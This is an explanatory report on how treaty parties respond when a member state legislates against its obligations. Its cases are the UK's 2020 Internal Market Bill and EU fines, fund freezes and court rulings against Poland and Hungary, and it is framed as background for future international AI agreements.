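# What international AI agreements can do when a member state legislates noncompliance

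## When a state passes a law against its own treaty

Legislated noncompliance occurs when a member state enacts or authorises a breach of an international obligation in its domestic law. The government acts openly, publishing a bill, defending it and putting it to a vote. Governments have passed such laws against trade agreements, arms-control agreements and the founding treaties of the European Union. Other members have responded with fines, tariffs and sanctions, and sometimes have not responded at all. National parliaments now have AI rules they could legislate against, because the EU's AI Act binds 27 countries and the Council of Europe has a convention on AI. Researchers and campaigners have also drafted treaties that would limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and a state that joined one could later legislate against it.

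The United Kingdom came close to legislating noncompliance in 2020, and a minister admitted it in advance. The UK had left the EU that January under a Withdrawal Agreement, which included a protocol keeping Northern Ireland under some EU rules on goods and state aid (government subsidies to business) to avoid a customs border on the island of Ireland. The BBC's *Brexit* reports that on 8 September the Conservative MP Sir Bob Neill asked the Northern Ireland Secretary, Brandon Lewis, whether the government's new proposals might breach international obligations. Lewis replied that they did "break international law in a very specific and limited way". The Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Protocol* (2020) shows that he also cited a precedent, the Finance Act 2013, which overrides tax treaties where they conflict with a British rule against abusive tax avoidance. *Brandon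 Lewis admits the government plans to “break international law”* (Rea, 2020) reports that the government's most senior lawyer, Jonathan Jones, resigned the same day.

The government introduced the United Kingdom Internal Market Bill the next day. Most of it concerned trade between the four nations of the UK, and the dispute was over three of the clauses that dealt with the protocol. One let ministers change or disapply the exit procedures for goods moving from Northern Ireland to Great Britain. Another let them decide how the protocol's state aid rules would work in domestic law. Ministers could use both powers in ways that contradicted the Withdrawal Agreement, and a third clause gave their regulations effect "notwithstanding" any international or domestic law. The UK Government's *HMG Legal Position* acknowledged that nobody could enforce the rights in question in a British court. This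 removed what EU lawyers call direct effect, a person's ability to rely on a treaty provision before a national judge. The government accepted that the loss of direct effect would follow whether or not ministers ever made an incompatible regulation.

The EU called an extraordinary meeting in London for 10 September and asked the UK to withdraw the clauses by the end of the month. On 28 September the UK confirmed that it would go ahead. On 1 October the European Commission (2020) sent a letter of formal notice, the first step in an infringement procedure, through which the Commission can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. The Commission could do this because the Withdrawal Agreement kept the UK under the Court's jurisdiction during a transition period that ran to the end of the year. Although the bill had not yet passed, the Commission argued that the UK had already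 broken its duty of good faith by tabling it, and that enacting it would also flagrantly violate the protocol.

The UK Government's *Joint statement by the co-chairs of the EU-UK Joint Committee* (2020), published on 8 December, announced agreement in principle on the protocol and a British promise to withdraw the three clauses. StreetGuide's *United Kingdom Internal Market Bill* (2020) reproduces the Commons debate held two days later, in which the minister Paul Scully said the clauses were "no longer needed". The dispute ended in a settlement after three months, without a court ruling.

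It is hard to say which pressure led the government to drop the clauses. Scully called them a legal safety net in case talks in the Joint Committee failed, and credited the deal reached there for their removal. That deal covered medicines, chilled meats, export declarations and the test for goods "at risk" of entering the EU, so a defender of the bill could argue that the threat worked. Ed Miliband, for the opposition, replied that the committee had merely settled the issues it existed to settle. The House of Lords had also voted the clauses out of the bill, and the government wanted an internal market law in place by 1 January. The Commission's letter was probably the weakest of these pressures, since any judgment would have come well after that date.

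### What the term covers

Several other failures to comply with a treaty look similar but need different remedies. In a hidden violation, someone secretly does what the treaty forbids, though the state's laws may agree with it, so the other parties need inspectors. In an administrative failure, the government still accepts its duty but officials miss a deadline or lack staff, and money or advice may be enough to fix the problem. In a dispute over interpretation, the state argues that its law is compatible with the treaty, so the other side needs a tribunal or another agreed way to settle what the treaty means.

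A state that leaves a treaty lawfully does not breach it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, lets a party leave under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, Article 56 permits it only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty, unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. This matters for the British case because the 2020 clauses would have kept the UK in the Withdrawal Agreement while freeing it from the parts it disliked.

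Deliberate noncompliance is hard to separate in practice from a disputed reading of the treaty, because a government under pressure has good reason to present the first as the second. One week after Lewis's admission, Lord Keen, a government law officer, told the Lords that the UK was not trying to alter the treaty. *Bishop of Carlisle asks Government to reassure EU and UK citizens* (Church in Parliament, 2020) reproduces the exchange, in which he described the clauses as preventive measures for use if the other side committed a material breach or its conduct fundamentally changed British obligations. By June 2022, when the government was preparing another bill on the same protocol, ministers no longer admitted a breach. James Cleverly (2022) told the Commons that the government's actions were legal in international law, and declined to disclose the legal advice. A definition that required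 a government to admit a breach would therefore cover only those careless enough to do so. A better test compares the law with the treaty obligation, regardless of how ministers describe the law.

The words "enacts or authorises" also need care, since a breach may begin when a law passes or only when someone uses it. In its commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, takes the view that no general rule fits every case. Some obligations "may be breached by the mere passage of incompatible legislation". For others, passing a law does not necessarily breach the obligation if the state can still apply that law in a way that complies. If a treaty requires each party to keep a prohibition in its domestic law, repealing the prohibition is an immediate breach. If the treaty forbids only the conduct, a law permitting that conduct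 may not breach the treaty until someone engages in it.

The British bill had features of both. The goods and state aid powers were permissions. Hogarth stressed in *The Internal Market Bill breaks international law*, an Institute for Government comment, that they allowed ministers to break more law later. The bar on court challenges would have breached the agreement on the day it took effect.

### Why a statute changes the problem

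Detecting violations, which is hard in much of arms control, becomes trivial when a state publishes the evidence as law. The state's intent is usually clear as well, but everything after detection gets harder.

A hidden violation depends on people who know they are breaking the rules, and some of them may refuse or talk. Once parliament has legislated the violation, an official who refuses to carry it out is breaking domestic law. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes an example from Hungary's immigration rules. When a Hungarian security agency judges a foreigner to be a threat, its opinion binds the immigration authority, although neither the authority nor the foreigner may learn the reasons. The authority cannot weigh for itself whether expulsion is proportionate. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a rights group that has spent seven years on research, litigation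 and advocacy over these decisions, so she writes as a party to the argument. Her account still shows how a domestic rule can remove the discretion an official would need to comply with EU law.

Courts may not be able to enforce the treaty either. Under the "notwithstanding" clause in the British bill, the treaty would not have been a ground for judges to strike down a minister's regulation.

A government that has broken a treaty by executive order can often stop by issuing another order, but one that has used legislation needs the legislature's approval to reverse course. When the UK government agreed to drop the disputed clauses from a bill that had not yet passed, it still needed votes in both Houses, and some on its own side resisted. The Conservative MP Sir William Cash told the Commons that the clauses "remain needed" and tabled amendments to a tax bill for the same reason. If the bill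 had already become law, ministers would have needed a new act to undo it. The breach would have continued in the meantime, because under international law a continuing wrongful act lasts for as long as it conflicts with the obligation.

### What international law allows the other parties to do

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state that joined a treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The principle is older than the convention. In its first judgment, on the steamship *Wimbledon*, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Germany could not rely on its own neutrality orders to deny passage through the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened. The International Law Commission's commentary,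 in an extract from IHRDA, an African human rights institute, quotes a later formula: "the provisions of municipal [national] law cannot prevail over those of the treaty".

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set out what follows when a state breaches an international obligation. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely cite them as a statement of customary international law. Under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a parliament is an organ of the state, just as a ministry or a court is, so its acts count as the state's acts. The state must stop the breach, continue to perform the obligation and make full reparation. The articles do not require a domestic judge to strike the statute down, so it can remain valid in domestic law even though it is wrongful under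 international law.

Other parties can respond by loosening the treaty itself. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies to a material breach, which means either a repudiation that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then suspend or terminate. A treaty with many parties offers more routes:

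- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position.

Collective suspension requires the agreement of every party except the violator, so a single ally of the violator can block it. A more serious problem is that suspension releases the compliant parties from their obligations and does nothing directly to make the violator meet its own. Suspension may be a real threat in a trade deal, where each side wants what the other provides. But if the parties agreed to refrain from something dangerous, releasing them increases the danger.

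A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as withholding performance of a different treaty, that an injured state may take to bring the violator back into compliance, but not simply to punish it. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the violator complies. It may not involve the threat or use of force, or suspend obligations that protect fundamental human rights.

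The law is less settled on who may take countermeasures. The articles treat every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others, which would describe many arms limits. Where a treaty protects a collective interest, any party may demand that the breach stop. But Article 54 leaves a party that is not itself injured with only "lawful measures" and does not say whether those include countermeasures. States can avoid this uncertainty by writing their own enforcement system, because special rules displace the general ones. The EU and the World Trade Organization (WTO) have both done so.

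### National courts and the precedence of EU law

Whether a statute that conflicts with a treaty prevails inside a country depends on that country's constitution. In 2020 the UK Government described dualist systems, including those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in which a treaty binds domestically only so far as legislation gives it effect, and parliament may legislate against it. Dutch courts, by contrast, do not apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on all persons. In the United States, when a treaty applies directly, courts follow whichever came later, the treaty or the act of Congress, so a new statute can override an older treaty almost as completely as in Britain.

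The EU's Court of Justice makes a stronger claim, that EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law of every rank and national judges must not apply the conflicting rule. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal challenged this in two judgments that found parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice reads them, contrary to the Polish constitution. On 18 December 2025 the Court ruled against Poland. It also found that irregular appointments meant the tribunal was not an independent court, according to its press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025). *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026) summarizes the Court's holding that a national constitutional court cannot avoid the precedence of EU law by invoking constitutional identity or by ruling that the EU has exceeded its powers.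 Courthouse News described the Court's reasoning as being that a country that joins the EU can no longer invoke its constitution against obligations it has accepted.

The Polish tribunal rejected the EU court's judgment, saying it rested on the false premise that European law outranks Polish law, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025). Precedence therefore gives judges who recognise it a legal reason to refuse to apply a contrary statute. A British judge facing the 2020 clauses would have had no such reason. Courts that dispute precedence have to be moved by other means.

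### Six responses

When governments have gone through with such laws, the other parties have responded in six ways, often in combination:

- A court can rule that the law is a breach, and can order interim measures that suspend it until the case is decided.
- The violator can lose money, through a daily penalty for disobeying a court or through the withholding of funds it would otherwise receive.
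- Fellow members can take away rights of membership, such as the right to vote on common decisions.
- An injured state can retaliate, for example with trade barriers that the WTO has authorised.
- Sanctions can return automatically, through a snapback clause that restores them unless a vote keeps them lifted.
- The others can tolerate the law, although under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention a party that acquiesces may lose the right to suspend or end the treaty over the breach.

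## Poland's court laws and the EU's daily fines

The EU can take a member state to court over its laws and fine it for every day it disobeys the court. Poland incurred daily fines from November 2021 to June 2023 over a law on disciplining judges, and rewrote part of the law during that time. Hungary has faced daily fines since June 2024 over its asylum rules, and still had not complied when Viktor Orbán's government lost power in 2026.

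### From first letter to fine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, may open an infringement procedure when it suspects a breach, but nothing obliges it to. It can also close a case at any point, even if the state has not fixed the problem, as the European Court of Auditors explains in *Enforcing EU law* (2024). The stages come from Articles 258 and 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union:

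1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice describing the suspected breach. The state normally has two months to answer, as in the batch of cases in EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026).
2. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it issues a reasoned opinion, a formal statement of why it thinks the state is breaking EU law, with a last deadline to comply.
3. The Commission refers the state to the Court of Justice.
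4. The Court gives judgment. A state that loses must comply without delay, but the judgment usually carries no fine. The exception is for states that have failed to notify the Commission of the national measures that carry out a directive, which the Court can fine straight away.
5. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission sends another letter and can then refer it to the Court a second time, asking for penalties.
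6. In a second judgment the Court can order a lump sum, a daily penalty or both.

Few cases reach the later steps on this list. The Commission was pursuing close to 2,000 cases in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). It had opened 874 in the year to the end of July and closed 499 after states acted. In 2025 it opened 552 and sent 71 to the Court, as Bonini reported in *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures* (2026).

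The auditors, who followed cases for longer, found that of the 7,653 cases the Commission both opened and closed between 2012 and 2023, three-quarters ended at the first letter and 265, or 3.5%, reached a first referral. Only 13 of those needed the further letter that follows a lost judgment, and none had closed after a second referral. That last figure makes the system look slightly more effective than it is, because a case never closes if the state pays its fine and keeps its law. The auditors found that some states had been paying for several years without correcting the breach.

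Nearly two-thirds of the cases opened in those years began automatically, when a state missed the deadline for writing a directive into national law. Most of those governments were late but did not object to the rule. The success rate is therefore weak evidence that a letter from Brussels would sway a government that has passed a contrary law on purpose and means to keep it.

The procedure is also slow. Cases that closed after a first judgment took about 4.7 years, and those that needed the follow-up letter took about six. The Commission can shorten the wait by asking for interim measures under Article 279 of the same treaty. A single judge, normally the Court's Vice-President, can then order the state to suspend its law until the Court rules, and can add a daily penalty if the state disobeys.

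### The law on disciplining judges

Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015 and began remaking the courts. On 20 December 2019 parliament passed a law that critics called the "muzzle law". It created new disciplinary offences for judges and stopped most courts from questioning whether another court was legitimate or independent, as Diritti Comparati's *Don't try to discipline your judges* explains. Only designated chambers of the Supreme Court could still do so.

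The law mattered to other member states because national judges apply most EU law. A Polish judge who suspected that a colleague's appointment was irregular might have a duty under EU law to look into it, and could now be punished for doing so. The disciplinary case would go to the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber. The chamber's independence was in doubt, and it could authorise a judge's arrest. Judges also had to declare their membership of associations and any past membership of a political party, for publication online.

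The Commission took more than fifteen months to bring the case to the Court of Justice. It sued on 1 April 2021 and asked for interim measures at the same time, according to *Republic of Poland v European Commission* (2025), a later ruling by the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. On 14 July the Court of Justice's Vice-President ordered Poland to suspend the contested provisions and the effects of Disciplinary Chamber decisions that exposed judges to prosecution or arrest. Poland had a month to report what it had done. It instead asked the Court of Justice to cancel the order, and lost on 6 October.

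By then the Commission had asked for a fine. On 27 October the Vice-President set it at €1 million a day, to run until Poland obeyed the interim order or the Court decided the case. The Commission counted the fine from 3 November, when Poland received notice. That was just over seven months after the lawsuit began, which is fast compared with the ordinary procedure, but the law was already almost two years old.

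In June 2022 the Polish parliament passed another law, which the government told the Commission met the order in full. The Commission disagreed. In April 2023 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice found that the changes met the order "to a significant degree" but not completely, and halved the fine to €500,000 a day.

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its final judgment in case C-204/21 on 5 June 2023. The Commission won on every point, according to the Court's *The Polish justice reform of December 2019 infringes EU law* (2023). The Court found that the mere prospect of coming before the Disciplinary Chamber could affect a judge's independence. It also found that the new offences were worded loosely enough for the authorities to use them against judges who applied EU standards or referred questions to the Court.

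The judgment confirming Poland's breach also ended the daily fine, because a penalty attached to an interim order lapses when the case closes. Poland still owed the sums that had built up. To obtain a new fine, the Commission would have had to refer the case to the Court a second time and show that Poland was ignoring the judgment.

### Who decides what the EU may order

The Polish government argued that it had no duty to obey, citing a ruling by its Constitutional Tribunal. On 14 July 2021, the day of the interim order, the Tribunal ruled in case P 7/20 that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by ordering measures about the organisation of Polish courts. The Tribunal held that the articles of the constitution that give EU law precedence did not cover such orders.

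The Tribunal's judgment in K 3/21 followed on 7 October, twenty days before the fine, in a case that the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, had brought. This time the Tribunal went well beyond interim measures. It held that parts of the EU's founding treaty conflicted with the constitution if they allowed EU bodies to act outside the powers Poland had given them, or allowed Polish judges to set the constitution aside or review the appointment of other judges.

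Poland's position has a serious argument behind it. The EU has only the powers that its members have conferred on it, and no treaty article gives it the power to run national courts. If the EU's own court always decides when the EU has exceeded its powers, the limit depends on the restraint of an institution it is supposed to bind. Poland pointed out that constitutional courts in many other member states also claim the right to check whether the EU has exceeded its powers. Germany's constitutional court had used that right in 2020 against a Court of Justice ruling on central bank bond purchases.

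The Court of Justice accepted that each state organises its own courts, but said that it must respect its EU obligations in doing so. Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union obliges states to provide effective legal protection wherever EU law applies, and a court under political control cannot provide it. A state's own constitution does not excuse it from that duty. When Poland raised P 7/20 again in the dispute over its debt, the General Court held that a national constitutional court's view "in no way alters" the assessment.

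On the substance, the Court of Justice has the better case. If a government can punish judges for applying EU standards, every other EU rule in that country depends on the government's goodwill. The Court's argument that it has the final say is weaker, because it assumes the authority that Poland was disputing. Each court is supreme within its own legal order, and neither can refute the other using only the law of that order. The Court ruled against the Tribunal in December 2025, more than four years after K 3/21. The ruling carried no fine because it was a first judgment, and the Tribunal rejected it.

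### Collecting from a state that will not pay

Poland refused to pay, and the Commission collected the money anyway. It recorded a debt of €1 million for each day, asked for payment, sent a formal notice with interest, and then subtracted the debt from money the EU owed Poland. For the sixty days from 30 August to 28 October 2022, it decided to deduct €60.27 million from a farm payment. No Polish court or minister had to agree. This worked because Poland received large sums in agricultural and regional development funds. An organisation that pays its members nothing would have had to wait for the government to agree to pay.

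The fines total €556.5 million before interest, based on the dates and rates in the court's orders (534 days at the full rate and 45 at half). IntelliNews' *EU's top court strikes at the heart of Polish government's judicial reform* gives €565 million, which does not match those dates.

Poland sued to recover the fines that the Commission had deducted for the period after the June 2022 law took effect. These came to about €320.2 million with interest, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Poland argued mainly that it had owed nothing since that law took effect. Failing that, it argued that it had owed only half, because the Vice-President had later decided that the same law justified a reduction.

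The General Court rejected both claims on 5 February 2025. The reduction applied only from the day the Vice-President ordered it. Until then the Commission had to collect the full amount, because letting the Commission adjust the fine for partial compliance would have undermined the authority of the order. The court also noted that Poland could have asked for a reduction from 15 July 2022 but waited until 10 March 2023. The request succeeded six weeks later. If Poland had applied on 15 July 2022 and won the same reduction just as quickly, it would have saved about €119 million.

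Poland also incurred daily penalties in a separate dispute, for disobeying an interim order in a case the Czech Republic had brought over the Turów lignite mine near their border. The two governments later settled, but in January 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Poland's appeal over the €68.5 million that the Commission had deducted, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal against judgment of General Court* reports. The settlement did not erase the penalties retroactively, according to MLex's *Poland loses EU court appeal against Turów daily mining fine* (2026). A government therefore cannot count on a settlement to cancel daily fines that have already accrued.

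### What the fines changed in Poland

The June 2022 law is the best evidence that the fines worked. It came seven months after they began, abolished the Disciplinary Chamber and, in the Vice-President's view, did much of what the interim order required. Before the fines, Poland had tried to have that order cancelled.

Two things weaken that evidence. First, the Commission was also withholding pandemic recovery money, worth many times as much as the fines, until Poland met conditions on judicial independence. The 2022 law responded to both pressures, and the larger sum probably mattered more. Second, the government gave up less than the abolition suggests. It put a new Supreme Court chamber in charge of disciplinary cases and kept enough of the old system that the fine continued at half rate.

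The government showed no sign of backing down after the final judgment. The justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, said the Court was "encroaching on competences it doesn't have" and called it corrupt, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's disciplinary system for judges infringed European law, finds EU court* (2023). Kirst, a specialist in European law at Dublin City University, thought the judgment was unlikely to change the government's stance and highlighted the talks on recovery money.

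Voters removed that government in October 2023. A coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in December, accepted the authority of the EU's courts and promised to carry out their rulings. In 2024 the Commission released the recovery money and ended the Article 7 proceedings against Poland, largely on the basis of promised reforms.

Passing those reforms was harder because President Andrzej Duda, who came from Law and Justice, did not sign them. Parliament approved bills to rebuild the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, and the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2024 Duda sent them to the Tribunal itself for review, and this blocked them as effectively as a veto. The coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto, so he could also block its other court bills. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, took office in August 2025 with Law and Justice's backing and the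 same power.

The fines and the election had almost opposite results. Under the fines, a hostile government amended the statute but kept denying the Court's authority. After the election, a friendly government accepted that authority but could not get its main court reforms past the president. It also kept contesting the fines. The hearing on the €320.2 million took place in July 2024, and Poland appealed in the Turów case after losing in the General Court that May.

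### Hungary's asylum fine

The Court of Justice fined Hungary through a slower procedure. In December 2020 it ruled that Hungary was unlawfully restricting access to asylum and removing people across its border without the safeguards EU law requires. Hungary did not comply, so the Commission took the country back to the Court. On 13 June 2024, in case C-123/22, the Court ordered Hungary to pay a lump sum of €200 million, plus €1 million for each day until it complied.

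No final judgment ends a penalty of this kind, and it has already cost Hungary about twice as much as Poland's court law cost Poland. By the start of December 2026, the daily fines had reached about €900 million, bringing the total to roughly €1.1 billion. Hungarian press accounts fit that estimate. In June, Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026) put the loss at more than 300 billion forints. By September, Sereg had asked in *Miért fizet az állam napi egymillió eurós bírságot?* (2026) what the country could have done with a billion euros.

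Hungary missed the September 2024 deadline for paying the lump sum, and the Commission again turned to deductions. In the Polish case, the Commission generally made deductions within five months of the debt arising. If it has acted as quickly with Hungary, it has already recovered most of what Hungary owes.

Orbán's government did not comply despite almost two years of daily fines. Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party defeated Orbán in the 2026 election, wants to end the fines but has not offered to relax border policy. He hoped for a deal by the end of the year that would satisfy the Court and keep the southern border protected, as Bódog reported in *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter* (2026). Márton Hajdu, a Tisza member of parliament, said in early December that the fines could end soon, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026). The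 Commission was still insisting on full compliance.

Hungary's most likely way to end the fine is to let two temporary measures lapse, which would not require parliament to vote for repeal. Коммерсантъ's *Венгрия приближается к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* (2026) reports that both expire at the end of 2026. One is a state of crisis over mass migration, and the other requires people to go to a Hungarian embassy abroad to register their intention to seek asylum. The government's budget plan for 2027 no longer sets money aside for the fine.

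Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) reports that experts did not expect this to satisfy the Court. ma.hu's *Az EB kapcsolatban áll a magyar hatóságokkal a migrációs bírság ügyében* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said in September that the fine came from a Court judgment, so it was for Hungary and the Court to examine what steps were possible. The Polish ruling concerned interim penalties, but if the Commission cannot reduce those for partial compliance, it probably has little room to reduce Hungary's fine. If Hungary removed two laws but officials kept turning asylum seekers away at the border, part of the breach would remain and the fine could continue into 2027.

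## Hungary, Article 7 and frozen EU money

The EU's daily fines each punish disobedience over a particular law. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union covers a government's record as a whole and can end with the other members suspending its vote on EU decisions, though they have never done so. Hungary lost more when the EU withheld money from it, but Viktor Orbán's government kept a 2021 law restricting LGBTI content. The Hungarian parliament repealed that law in October 2026, six months after Orbán lost an election.

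### Why one ally can block Article 7

The procedure protects the values in Article 2 of the same treaty, which include democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights. It has three stages, each with its own vote:

1. A third of the member states, the European Parliament or the Commission can ask the Council, where national ministers meet, to declare a clear risk of a serious breach. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the Council must first hear the accused government and may send it recommendations. The declaration needs four-fifths of the Council's members and Parliament's consent.
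2. The European Council, made up of heads of state and government, can find that a serious and persistent breach exists. Only the Commission or a third of the states can propose this. The finding requires unanimity, as well as the consent of two-thirds of the votes cast in Parliament.
3. The Council can then suspend some of the state's rights. These may include its voting rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures*. This takes a qualified majority, which ECNL (2025), a legal centre for civil society groups, puts at 72% of the participating states with 65% of their population.

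The accused state has no vote in its own case, so 21 of the other 26 members must support the warning and 19 the suspension. Between those two stages, any one of the 26 can stop the process by voting against the finding of breach.

A state under the Article 7 procedure also keeps its vote in any other state's case. From 2018 the EU had cases open against both Hungary and Poland, so each government could veto a finding against the other. Running the two cases side by side would not have removed either veto. Hungary could no longer count on Poland once Tusk took office, but any other government could still have blocked a finding against Hungary.

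The Council never issued even the first-stage warning. The veto does not explain this, because six governments would have had to withhold their votes to block the warning. A more likely explanation is that ministers disliked judging one another, and that a lost vote would have looked like an acquittal.

### Hearings without a vote

The Commission opened the Polish case in 2017. The European Parliament opened the Hungarian one in September 2018, citing concerns about judicial independence, corruption, media freedom and the rights of minorities and migrants. Hungarian representatives then answered other governments' questions many times. The Council could have sent Hungary a recommendation without imposing any sanction, but it never did, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026) points out.

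The European Parliament sent two missions to Hungary and published critical reports in 2022 and 2025. In November 2025 it adopted another resolution, by 415 votes to 193 with 28 abstentions. In *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, Parliament said that the situation had become considerably worse since 2018 and complained that the Commission and the Council had failed to act decisively.

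Article 7 may still have worried Orbán. bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* cites a report by the investigative site Vsquare, in which anonymous sources close to the government said he had come to see it as a genuine threat. He reportedly feared that the opposition Tisza party would exploit it in the 2026 election. Even if he was worried, he did not repeal the 2021 law.

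The Polish case also ended without a vote on sanctions. The Commission had started the case, so in 2024 it could withdraw its proposal.

### Taking the decision away from the veto

Kirst traces budget conditionality to the Commission's justice department in 2017, when officials had recognised that tools such as Article 7 were not working. The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), which has applied since January 2021. The Commission proposes measures and the Council adopts them by qualified majority (55% of the states with 65% of the population), so Hungary and one ally could not block them.

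The EU could avoid unanimity because it wrote the regulation as a budget rule, under the treaty article on financial rules. That choice also narrowed the regulation's reach, because the Commission has to show that a breach of the rule of law harms the EU's budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a sufficiently direct way. Rigged public contracts easily meet that test, unlike a ban on showing gay characters to children.

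On 15 December 2022 the Council used the regulation against Hungary, suspending about €6.3 billion of cohesion funding, which pays for development in poorer regions. The reasons included failings in public procurement, prosecutions and the control of conflicts of interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. The Council also restricted access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research programme for Hungarian universities that belonged to public interest trusts, foundations that had received state assets from Orbán's government.

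The EU withheld other money under separate rules:

- Most of Hungary's remaining cohesion funding depended on judicial independence and on respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- About €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund depended on a list of reforms, which the Commission calls milestones.

The Charter condition covered the 2021 child-protection law, which the budget regulation could hardly address. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) lists the law's conflict with the Charter among the reasons some money stayed blocked.

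### The release of December 2023

Orbán's government changed laws to get EU money. It reformed the judiciary, and on 13 December 2023 it published the last law the Commission had asked for. The Commission then lifted a general block on nearly €22 billion of cohesion funds. Portfolio reported that the Commission confirmed this decision the same day, a few hours after Hungary notified it. Other conditions still applied to part of the €22 billion, so Hungary could claim about €10.2 billion.

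EU leaders met the next day. Hungary had been threatening to veto the opening of membership talks with Ukraine and a €50 billion aid package for the country. Orbán left the room so that the others could approve the talks, but he blocked the aid until February.

The Commission could argue that Hungary had passed the required law and was entitled to the money, but the timing made the decision look like a payment for Orbán's cooperation. The European Parliament challenged the decision before the Court of Justice (Eunews, 2025). In 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee cited practical problems with the reform's results as a reason to check how new rules work before rewarding them.

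The measures under the budget regulation lasted longer. In December 2024 Hungary notified the Commission of a law on conflicts of interest on the boards of the trusts, but the Commission found it insufficient and kept the measures. The Commission alone had decided to release the €10.2 billion, whereas lifting the 2022 suspension also required a vote in the Council, which probably made the suspension harder to bargain away.

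Hungary could not recover all of the suspended money, because under the regulation, suspended funding expires at the end of the second year after the budget year it belongs to. The Council had suspended about €6.3 billion, and by autumn 2026 only €4.2 billion remained to be restored. The other €2.1 billion had almost certainly expired at the end of 2024 and 2025. That is nearly twice what Hungary's asylum fine had cost by December 2026.

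### The 2021 law before the Court

The Hungarian parliament adopted the law on 15 June 2021. Its title referred to tougher action against paedophile offenders and the protection of children. The law restricted minors' access to content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality, gender reassignment or "deviation" from a person's sex at birth. It applied to broadcasting and advertising, among other areas.

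The Commission opened an infringement procedure a month later. *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives the later dates. The Commission decided in July 2022 to go to court but did not file the case, C-769/22, until that December. The Court of Justice heard it in November 2024 and ruled on 21 April 2026, almost five years after Hungary's parliament passed the law. The law stayed in force throughout, and in March 2025 the government extended its restrictions to public assemblies.

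The Commission won on every ground. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026) sets out four sets of breaches:

- The law restricted the freedom to provide and receive services, including under EU directives on broadcasting and online commerce.
- It seriously interfered with Charter rights to non-discrimination, private and family life, and freedom of expression and information. The Court also found a breach of the right to human dignity, for the first time.
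- It separately breached Article 2 of the treaty, the list of founding values.
- It widened access to the criminal records of sex offenders without saying precisely enough who could see them and when, in breach of data protection law.

Hungary mainly argued that the law protected children and the right of parents to educate them according to their convictions. The Court accepted that both aims can justify restrictions on content, and that governments have some freedom to decide what harms minors where the EU has no common rule. But the law treated any portrayal of homosexuality or gender reassignment as harmful, whatever the content. In the Court's view, this stigmatised people for who they were, and the law's title added to the stigma by associating them with convicted paedophiles. The discrimination interfered with the essence of the rights concerned, so children's interests could not justify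 it.

Hungary also relied on its national identity, which the EU treaty requires the Union to respect. The Court held that a state cannot use its identity to justify a law that breaches the founding values.

The finding on Article 2 was new. Lawyers had long argued over whether the article creates duties that a court can enforce or only states principles. De Groot relates the ruling to the "Copenhagen dilemma", in which the EU can refuse entry to a candidate country that fails to respect its values but has far fewer tools once that country is a member. The Court held that a state must keep respecting those values after it joins to enjoy the rights of membership.

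The Court set a high threshold, counting only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches that are incompatible with the EU's identity as a common legal order in a pluralist society. In *Hungary*, a chronicle of the year's rule-of-law developments, Wahl (2026) regards the ruling as a new but limited tool against governments that turn illiberal. De Groot thinks the ruling leaves open many questions about when the Court could make such a finding again.

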